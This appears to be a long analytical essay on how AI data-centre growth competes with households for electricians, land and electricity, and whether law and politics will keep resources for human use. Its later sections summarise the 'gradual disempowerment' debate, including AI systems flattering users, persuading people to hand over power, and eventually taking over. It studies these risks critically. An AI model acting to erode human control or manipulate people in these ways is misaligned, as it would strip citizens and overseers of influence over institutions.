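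An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so a sudden boom starts close to the case in the table's first row. Whether training can catch up depends on how fast construction grows. If each builder's output stayed the same, the 17% annual growth in capacity implied by BloombergNEF's forecast would require almost twice as many builders after four years, and the 45% from Hanson's model would require more than four times as many.

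### Many builders, few permanent staff

A data centre needs far fewer people to run it than to build it. The economists Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, put the typical on-site staff of a hyperscale campus, the kind that large cloud and AI companies build for themselves, at 50 to 200. Meta's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction jobs at the peak and has created more than 300 permanent ones, according to the magazine Site Selection. AI's demand for building workers therefore depends mainly on how much new capacity companies add each year, and it would fall sharply if they stopped expanding.

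Forecasts for new projects often give much larger numbers. In Brazil, the consultancy FGV Projetos estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would create about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones, according to the paper *Data Centers* (2026). The companies Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the estimate. It includes indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers, which FGV calculated from a table of what each industry buys from the others (an input–output matrix).

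Such calculations usually assume that workers are available for every job. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data centre, the method counts the data centre job but does not subtract the hospital job. The figure of 12,560 jobs is therefore a better guide to how much labour the project would use than to how many more people would have work.

### What the county studies measured

Researchers can better estimate the net effect by comparing places that gained a data centre with places that did not. Ma says two such studies show that private employment rises by 3.5% to 5% after a county gets its first large data centre, but the studies support only part of that claim.

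The lower figure comes from *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026), which tracks counties before and after their first data centre opened and compares them with similar counties that had none. Employment was about 0.9% higher over the first three years and 3.5% higher in the longer term. The long-term gain was 4.1% in metropolitan counties and negligible elsewhere. Cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that data centres rely on.

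The other study, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), found that a county's employment grew by an extra 3.9% between 1995 and 2020 for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in its total data-centre revenue. It did not estimate the effect of a first data centre.

Companies may build data centres in places that are already growing. To separate the effect of data centres from that growth, Alvarez and colleagues predicted each county's data-centre growth from its distance to long-distance fibre-optic lines, its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, and the growth of data centres abroad. However, counties with many graduates in 1980 may have grown faster for other reasons. When the researchers compared only counties within the same state, the employment effect fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. A version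 that compared counties with and without data centres implied an employment gain of more than 17%, which is hard to believe because data centres employ so few people.

The 5% figure matches an early draft by Bahar and Wright, though Ma does not cite it as the source. They have since revised their results, and the change shows how much the estimate depends on which places are compared. The draft compared 93 counties that had gained a large data centre with weighted mixtures of counties that had none, and found a 4–5% rise in private employment, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county. For the revision, they expanded the sample and compared places where developers had built data centres with places where developers had announced projects but cancelled them. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* gives the revised estimate as roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county.

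| Study | Comparison | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without a data centre | 3.5% in the longer term |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with different data-centre growth | 3.9% per 2.7-fold rise in revenue |
| Bahar and Wright, draft | Mixtures of counties without a large data centre | 4–5%, or about 4,400 jobs |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with cancelled projects | About 100–200 jobs |

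The revised estimate is based on gains in data processing and telecommunications, so it may leave out jobs in other industries. Its comparison is still more convincing, because developers had judged both groups of places suitable. But there were only 52 cancelled projects, and some may have been cancelled because of a problem, such as a weak power supply, that also held back other local employers.

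### Whether other places lose workers

The jobs a county gains from AI construction may come from another county. Suppose two counties have 10,000 jobs each, and 100 electricians leave the second to work on a data centre in the first. The first now has 10,100 jobs and the second 9,900. A study that compared them would find a gain of about 2%, although the total number of jobs has not changed.

In a draft paper, Bahar and Wright tested in two ways whether counties with hyperscale data centres gained jobs at their neighbours' expense. In adjacent counties, private employment rose slightly for a few years, then returned to about where it would otherwise have been. Across whole commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market), it was 1.7% higher after six years. These results suggest that neighbours' losses were not the main source of the host counties' gains.

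The draft found 11% more construction jobs in host counties but only a statistically insignificant 0.3% more in commuting zones. Bahar and Wright attribute this to the concentration of building work at the site. Averaging over a larger area would shrink the effect, but probably not by that much. The zone-wide gain in total employment was about 40% of the gain in host counties, and the same ratio would have left a construction gain of over 4%. Builders may therefore have come largely from elsewhere in the zone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the draft's main results have changed.

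Workers can also come from much farther away, but Bahar and Wright acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. The full hotels in Abilene suggest that many builders there are not local. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary of Yue and Zeng's research, says rural data centres bring in many specialised services from outside the county. If workers who travel to a data centre would otherwise have built homes in a city, those homes may be delayed hundreds of miles away.

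County average wages are also a poor guide to electricians' pay. Yue and Zeng found average wages rose by about 5%, while Brookings reports no change. If electricians make up 1% of a county's workers, even a 20% pay rise for them would raise the average wage by about 0.2%.

The evidence on housing is similarly indirect. Brookings reports that home prices rose by 2% to 5%, which could be because more people wanted to live in these places or because builders lost workers to data centres. Yue and Zeng found a 16.1% rise in building permits, which gives no sign that local construction was being displaced. But according to Georgia Tech's summary, the permits reflect construction connected with the data centres, so home building may not have increased.

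### Chip factories in Arizona

The chip factories around Phoenix, Arizona, give a better idea of how quickly a large city can find more builders. The chipmakers TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion to Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, through the 2030s. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Wu and Liu, compares the county's employment from spring 2021 to the end of 2025 with that of a weighted mixture of similar counties.

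Employment at firms that construct nonresidential buildings averaged 33% above the expected level. At building equipment contractors, which include electrical and plumbing firms, it was 13% above. Together, these firms had about 9,700 more jobs than expected. Net employment in chip manufacturing did not measurably change, because cuts at Intel offset TSMC's hiring. As with data centres, most of the early demand was for people to build the factories.

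The 13% covers all the county's electrical and plumbing firms, so the county as a whole gained workers in these trades. The factories therefore cannot have been staffed only by electricians from other local projects. Wu and Liu's comparison leaves out the six neighbouring counties, so it doesn't show whether the workers left jobs there. It also doesn't show how many electricians were still available to home builders.

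Consumer prices and house prices in the county rose 4 to 5 percentage points more than in the comparison counties. Wu and Liu do not claim that the factories caused this, because the pandemic also affected prices. If the factories did raise prices, a worker who moved from a low-paid job into construction could still have been better off, but a tenant whose pay had not changed would have been worse off.

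### A model in which workers build AI

AI companies compete for engineers and researchers as well as builders. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy in which producing AI requires workers whom other firms also want. They divide workers into three kinds. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can do, but can also help to develop AI. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are essential for building AI and useful in other firms. Final-goods workers, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

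In simplified notation, the model is

X = A × S₁^p × C₁^(1 − p)

Y = (S₂ + X)^a × C₂^b × F^c

X is the amount of AI, A is the productivity of AI production, and Y is the output of everything else. S₁ and C₁ are the substitutable and complementary workers who build AI, S₂ and C₂ are the same two types of worker employed elsewhere, and F is final-goods workers. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. S₂ and X are added together, so one unit of AI replaces one substitutable worker.

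The example in Jackson and Kanik's charts has equal numbers of each kind of worker, with a, b and c each set to one-third and p to one-half. Before AI, everyone earns the same. One substitutable and one complementary worker can together build A units of AI, which replace A workers. Firms produce no AI until A reaches 2, the first threshold, because below that they would be using two workers to replace fewer than two.

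Above it, both substitutable and complementary workers start moving into AI production. At the second threshold, about 3.46 in this example, AI has fully displaced substitutable workers from the rest of the economy, and all of them now help to build AI. The table gives wages as a percentage of their level before AI, calculated from the model's equations:

| Productivity of AI production | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Final-goods wage and total output | Complementary workers building AI |
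|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 3 | 65 | 146 | 105 | 28% |
| 3.46 | 55 | 165 | 110 | 33% |
| 6 | 66 | 198 | 132 | 33% |
| 20.8 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 33% |

Between the thresholds, substitutable workers' pay falls because employers will pay them no more than the cost of the AI that could replace them. Complementary workers' pay rises faster than output because both AI companies and other firms want to hire them. Final-goods workers' pay rises in line with output. Above the second threshold, all three wages grow at the same rate, but substitutable workers do not regain their old pay until AI production is six times as productive as it was at that threshold. If substitutable workers could not help build AI, there would be no second threshold and their pay would keep falling.

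In the model, AI production draws a third of complementary workers away from other firms, yet total output rises, so losing workers to AI need not make an economy poorer. But it can make some services much harder to afford. At the second threshold, a substitutable worker has to work three days to pay for one day of a complementary worker's time, up from one day before AI. The model has only one consumer good, so it cannot show which goods would become more expensive, but if electricians were in the position of its complementary workers, wiring a home would.

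The model also gives a reason to doubt that training would solve the problem. Between the thresholds, the ratio of complementary workers' pay to substitutable workers' pay depends only on how AI is produced. In this example it is (A/2)², however many workers of each kind there are. Translators who retrain as engineers earn more, but AI companies hire enough engineers to keep the ratio the same.

In the earlier example, training 200 electricians ended the shortage because the company wanted only 200. But if a lack of electricians limits the number of data centres, newly trained electricians may build more data centres, leaving home builders no better off. This is less likely if chips or electricity also limit construction, because AI companies could not then employ every new electrician. Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out those limits and the years that training takes.

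### If robots did the building

Jackson and Kanik assume that AI cannot replace the complementary workers who build it. Robots that could wire buildings, fit pipes and assemble more robots would make this assumption false for the building trades. Electricians would then be like the model's substitutable workers, and the cost of a robot would limit their pay. AI companies could expand without waiting for people to finish apprenticeships, until they ran short of something else, such as land, energy or materials.

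If robots did 90% of the electrical work on each data centre, the same number of electricians could complete ten times as many centres, but the supply of electricians would still limit construction. Their pay might stay high while companies needed them for the last 10%, then fall suddenly once robots could do that too, as in Restrepo's model.

Robots could build homes as well. Suppose a home costs $300,000, divided equally between labour, materials and land. If robots cut the cost of labour by 80% and nothing else changes, the price falls to $220,000. But cheap robot labour also lowers the cost of converting land to AI use. If the extra competition for land doubles its price, the home costs $320,000, which is $20,000 more than when people built it.

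A shortage of electricians makes homes more expensive to build, but it also slows the construction of data centres and power plants that compete with households for land and electricity. Robots that could do electricians' work would remove both effects. Whether people could then afford more housing would depend on how much of its cost was land, and on whether they still earned enough to bid for that land.

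## Whether law and politics will keep resources for human use

Many people who expect AI to transform the economy still don't expect anyone to starve, because governments can overrule markets. A legislature can cap the electricity that data centres use, keep them off farmland, or tax them and share out the money. Noah Smith's case for legal limits on data centres relies on this power. Others argue that governments protect people partly because governments need them, and that AI could remove that need.

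### Reasons to trust governments

Amartya Sen later argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press, because a government that faces elections has a strong reason to prevent one. Bengal in 1943 was under British rule, and its people could not vote out the government in London.

A richer economy can also more easily afford to protect people from rising prices. Suppose an economy produces 100 and everyone's food, housing and heating cost 20. If AI raises output tenfold, and competition for land and energy makes these necessities four times as expensive, they would cost 80 out of 1,000. The government would need 8% of output to provide them for everyone, compared with 20% before.

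Voters can keep resources without working. Retired people in rich democracies receive pensions and health care, and politicians rarely dare to cut them. But workers pay for most of these benefits and expect to retire too, so pensions are weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone works.

Highland tenants also gained protection through the vote, but very few could vote during the clearances. Parliament extended the vote to many crofters (small tenant farmers) in 1884, and the next year they helped elect several MPs to represent them. In 1886 a law gave crofters security of tenure and let a commission set fair rents. The law followed rent strikes and land occupations as well as the election, and it came too late for families who had already been evicted.

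### How people could lose influence without any seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI tried to take power. They think institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot function without people's work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

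Kulveit and colleagues start their argument with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Shops sell coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. As AI replaces workers, households receive less money and firms have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems might then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that people need, because too few customers could pay for them.

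Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. According to the paper, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less answerable to its citizens.

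Suppose a government is considering a plan to move electricity from households and ordinary businesses to data centres. The plan would lower people's incomes by 10% and raise AI profits by 10%. Its effect on tax revenue depends on who pays the taxes:

| Tax revenue from people | Tax revenue from AI companies | Effect of the plan on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | −8 + 2 = −6 |
| 20 | 80 | −2 + 8 = +6 |

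Officials who cared only about revenue would reject the plan in the first case and adopt it in the second, although people lose a tenth of their income in both.

AI could also weaken the other ways people restrain a government. Human soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, but a government that relied on AI for security would not face this risk. It might also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to understand the laws, let alone challenge them. AI would also produce much of the culture people consume, which could persuade them that handing over power is a good idea.

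Each step in replacing people with AI could be legal and attractive to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human supervision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay wealthy while their influence shrank, or might eventually struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked prosperous. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

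They also doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. Citizens who lived on payments from the state would lose their economic leverage over it, and the state would gain leverage over them. In a later post of his own, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people answer a worry about one institution by pointing to another. When he says automation could make people economically powerless, they reply that the state will redistribute. When he says the state may lose interest in people, they point to culture and democratic institutions. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but thinks all of these institutions would weaken at once because they would all depend less on people.

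This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes, without giving a reason, that governments will step in, but it does not show that every institution would fail together. A person's vote still counts in law when their work loses its value, so the dispute is largely about whether votes would be enough to keep resources for human use without economic leverage.

### The dispute with critics

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson agrees that governments may lose their incentive to look after citizens, but disputes the economic part of the argument. If people own the AI systems, the income that used to go to workers will go to those owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could multiply until competition drove those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AI systems' earnings. Davidson therefore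 expects power to become concentrated among a few people, rather than humans losing it altogether. In either case, a household without capital could lose access to land and energy.

Kulveit replied that ordinary investors would find it hard to own a representative share of an economy in upheaval, and that their property would depend on the state's willingness to protect it. A co-author added that wages limit the harm from losing property, because workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

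They also disagreed about whether formal ownership means control. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to use it. Another reader objected that English kings lost their powers through war, revolution and the threat of both, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The reader is right about the history, but the example still shows that someone can keep a legal title after losing the power that came with it.

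Davidson finds it hard to believe that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose control. There are only dozens of them, and if AI systems were honest, they could warn them in time to coordinate. One of the paper's authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before an AI takes over. Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the argument himself. In his version, hundreds of companies sell AI that flatters its users, and people come to see warnings as attacks on their side. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely.

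Davidson thinks the process would be gradual, so people could mostly deal with it as it appeared, with help from AI. Kulveit replies in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that a company or government will probably have built the most capable AI, so that AI may not represent ordinary citizens. By then, weaker AI systems would already have made the company or government less dependent on people.

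Davidson suggests one way to avoid permanent dependence on the state. The government would give everyone money from taxes on AI, and the law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. For example, $300,000 invested at 4% would provide $12,000 a year. To end this income, a later government would have to take people's property, which is usually harder than letting a benefit lapse. But $12,000 might not keep a person housed and fed if land and energy prices rose fast enough, so the investments would need to include some of these scarce inputs.

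### How different rules change the conversion calculation

The easy site from earlier earns $300 a year as a farm, which makes it worth $6,000 to the farmer, and $3,000 a year in AI use. Conversion costs $40,000. The table shows the most a builder could pay for the acre under various invented rules, first with those figures and then with better AI that earns $6,000 a year. The acre converts if the builder can pay at least $6,000:

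| Rule | AI use earns $3,000 a year | AI use earns $6,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| One-year pause | About $19,000 | About $76,000 |
| Builder must supply its own power, adding $15,000 to the conversion cost | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Charge of $800 a year for the grid | $4,000 | $64,000 |
| 20% tax on income from AI use | $8,000 | $56,000 |
| Zoning ban | Nothing | Nothing |

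A short pause only delays conversion. The connection rule and the grid charge keep the acre a farm at first, but they stop working when AI becomes more valuable, unless the government raises them. The tax doesn't prevent conversion, but it raises $600 a year. At 25%, it would keep the acre a farm and collect nothing from it, so a government has to decide how much it wants a tax to raise money and how much to protect land.

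A ban still works when AI improves, but it faces more pressure. It initially costs the farmer and the builder a combined $14,000, which rises to $74,000 with better AI, so they have over five times as much to gain from getting it repealed or finding a way around it.

A national or regional cap would act like a ban on further building once builders reached it. Until then, they could choose their sites, and permission to build would become valuable. The public would receive that value if the government auctioned the permits, but if it gave them away, the companies that obtained them would collect it as scarcity rent.

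### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large electricity users, and by no longer approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

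The requests in the queue added up to an estimated 474,000 megawatts, as Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reported. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Many of the projects were unlikely to go ahead, and ERCOT's sorting in September gives a better idea of the serious ones:

| ERCOT's provisional decision | Projects | Megawatts |
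|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66,400 |
| Second tier | 158 | 127,900 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302,200 |

Even the top tier would need nearly three-quarters as much power as the state's record peak. ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals when the governor issued his order (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), so the pause is not solely responsible for thinning the queue.

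The halt on environmental permits was incomplete and brief. In October, two campaign groups noticed that the regulator had cleared some construction permits despite the order. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system so that staff could check paper applications. By 16 November it was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid approvals seems to have lasted longer, since by 28 November National Law Review had found no notice lifting it.

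The politics of the pause support the confident view. Abbott had welcomed the industry but changed course as opposition grew among both Democrats and Republicans. He still lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed stricter laws. Nobody knows how many votes he lost over data centres, but politicians in a business-friendly state evidently thought voters cared about the issue, even though the people affected faced higher bills and water shortages, not starvation.

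### Making data centres bring or pay for their own power

Regulators can set conditions for connecting data centres to the grid. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a policy that Ireland's energy regulator adopted in 2025 because rapidly growing demand from data centres was affecting the electricity system. Under the policy, new data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they want to connect. Over time, they must also cover at least 80% of their annual electricity use with additional renewable generation in Ireland.

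This adds to the cost of conversion and makes data centres less of a burden on other users when power is short. But the policy also reopened a route to the grid after years when it was almost impossible to connect new data centres around Dublin, so it may lead to more of them. It is too early to judge the policy's effect on household bills.

In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after the tariff took effect, which suggests that many developers had reserved power they were not sure they needed.

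The tariff reduces the risk that households will pay for power lines built for data centres that never open, but it has much less effect on the price of electricity itself.

Texas regulators are considering a contract with similar aims. National Law Review reports that large users would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them, and their minimum bills would depend on their contracted peak demand. ERCOT could also reassign their transmission capacity in certain circumstances. Reassignment might have helped the housing developers in West London if data centres there had reserved capacity and left it idle.

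### Local bans and local revenue

Local governments in the United States have adopted hundreds of restrictions on data centres, including temporary bans, and residents have blocked individual projects. But the country has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so a developer can often try somewhere else. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data centre that would have used city water. The developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits and cool the computers with air, so the residents' opposition saved water but didn't keep the land or electricity for other uses.

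Local governments also compete to attract data centres. Suppose a project would cost a county $4 million a year in services and nuisance, and the company could afford $10 million a year in tax. If only one county had a suitable site, it could charge close to $10 million. If two did, they could undercut each other until the tax approached $4 million. Marciniak similarly argues that a few huge electricity customers can influence how a grid develops while remaining free to locate elsewhere.

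Loudoun County, Virginia, has grown to depend on data centres. Its tax revenue from them nearly equals the county government's operating budget, which excludes schools. Much of the money comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses value quickly, so the county needs companies to keep replacing their machines. If the companies left, the county would have to cut services or raise taxes on homes.

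This resembles the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, but the county does not always do what the industry wants. In March 2025, it ended rules that had let developers build data centres in some areas without a vote by the county's elected board. Residents benefit from the revenue through services and lower property taxes, but they also live with the buildings and power lines, and they still elect the board. Slowing new construction has been easier for the county than giving up its existing data centres would be.

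### When the law forces owners to give up land

Compulsory purchase, or eminent domain, lets a government buy property without the owner's consent, though it has to pay compensation. States often give utilities the same power. The company planning the 70-mile line through Maryland has taken landowners to court so that it can survey their property.

Courts usually base compensation for a forced sale on market value. A farmer who would not sell an acre for less than $25,000 but is paid its market value of $6,000 is $19,000 worse off by their own reckoning. For a power line, the utility usually buys only the right to use a strip of land, so the farmer keeps the field but has to put up with the pylons.

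Limits on eminent domain vary by state. Virginia's constitution forbids taking private property mainly for private enterprise, jobs or tax revenue, but it treats utility service as a public use. A data-centre developer there cannot force a farmer to sell a building site, but a utility can force the farmer to accept a power line that mostly serves data centres. Virginia law therefore protects landowners less from AI's demand for electricity than from its demand for building land.

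### Taxes that pay residents

If people can no longer earn enough from work, taxing AI or land and paying the proceeds to residents could help them bid for what they need. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how several redistribution proposals would affect incomes and inequality as AI progresses from being a tool to automating some essential tasks, and then all of them. It argues that wages would no longer serve to distribute income, so societies would need another way to do it.

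No government seems to have adopted a tax on computing power whose proceeds go directly to residents. The closest established example is Alaska's oil fund, which Smith also cites. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, which left each resident with roughly $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee the dividend.

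The payments have survived for more than four decades because they are popular, which supports the confident view. But an Alaskan who relied on the dividend for food would have been in serious trouble in 2016. Davidson's proposal would be safer in this respect, because residents would own the investments themselves.

A land tax can also hurt some of the people it should help. Suppose buyers compete for the easy site until its price reflects the $1,000 a year it could earn in AI use after conversion costs. With a yearly tax of 3% of market value, the price would settle at $12,500 and the tax would be $375. The farm earns only $300, so the farmer would have to sell or lose money. American states reduce this pressure by taxing much of their farmland on its value as a farm, but they then collect less from land that data centres have made valuable.

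*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI use, argues that governments should adopt such taxes soon, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It compares a state funded by AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens from oil revenue but give them little political power. These two countries support the idea that a state can become less accountable when it does not need people's taxes, but they are poor evidence that it would let citizens go hungry.

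### If governments no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers

The rules in Texas, Ireland, Ohio and Virginia come from governments that still depend on human taxpayers and officials, and AI does not yet produce most income anywhere. These rules show that voters can restrain data centres while companies and governments still need people, but not whether voters could still do so once most income came from AI.

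Oil states are only a rough guide to whether law and politics will keep resources for human use. Alaska stayed democratic through decades when oil provided most of its revenue, but it is part of a larger country with other sources of income, and its residents could move elsewhere for work. The Gulf monarchies became rich from oil before their citizens had much political power to lose. Alaska and the Gulf monarchies also still needed people to run their governments and keep order.

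There is no comparable evidence about a state that could fight wars and police its population without people. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments have needed human agents, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. One of them, replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the governments' economic need for them. If AI replaced soldiers as well as workers, a government would gain less from feeding people and have less reason to fear a revolt if it didn't.

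Laws that people pass now might still protect their access to resources later. A constitution could guarantee every resident a certain amount of energy, or shares in the land and companies that AI makes valuable. A later government would have to break or repeal those laws openly, which would give people some warning and a reason to unite. But courts depend on others to enforce their rulings, and if AI systems enforced them, these rights would be only as secure as the public's control over those systems.
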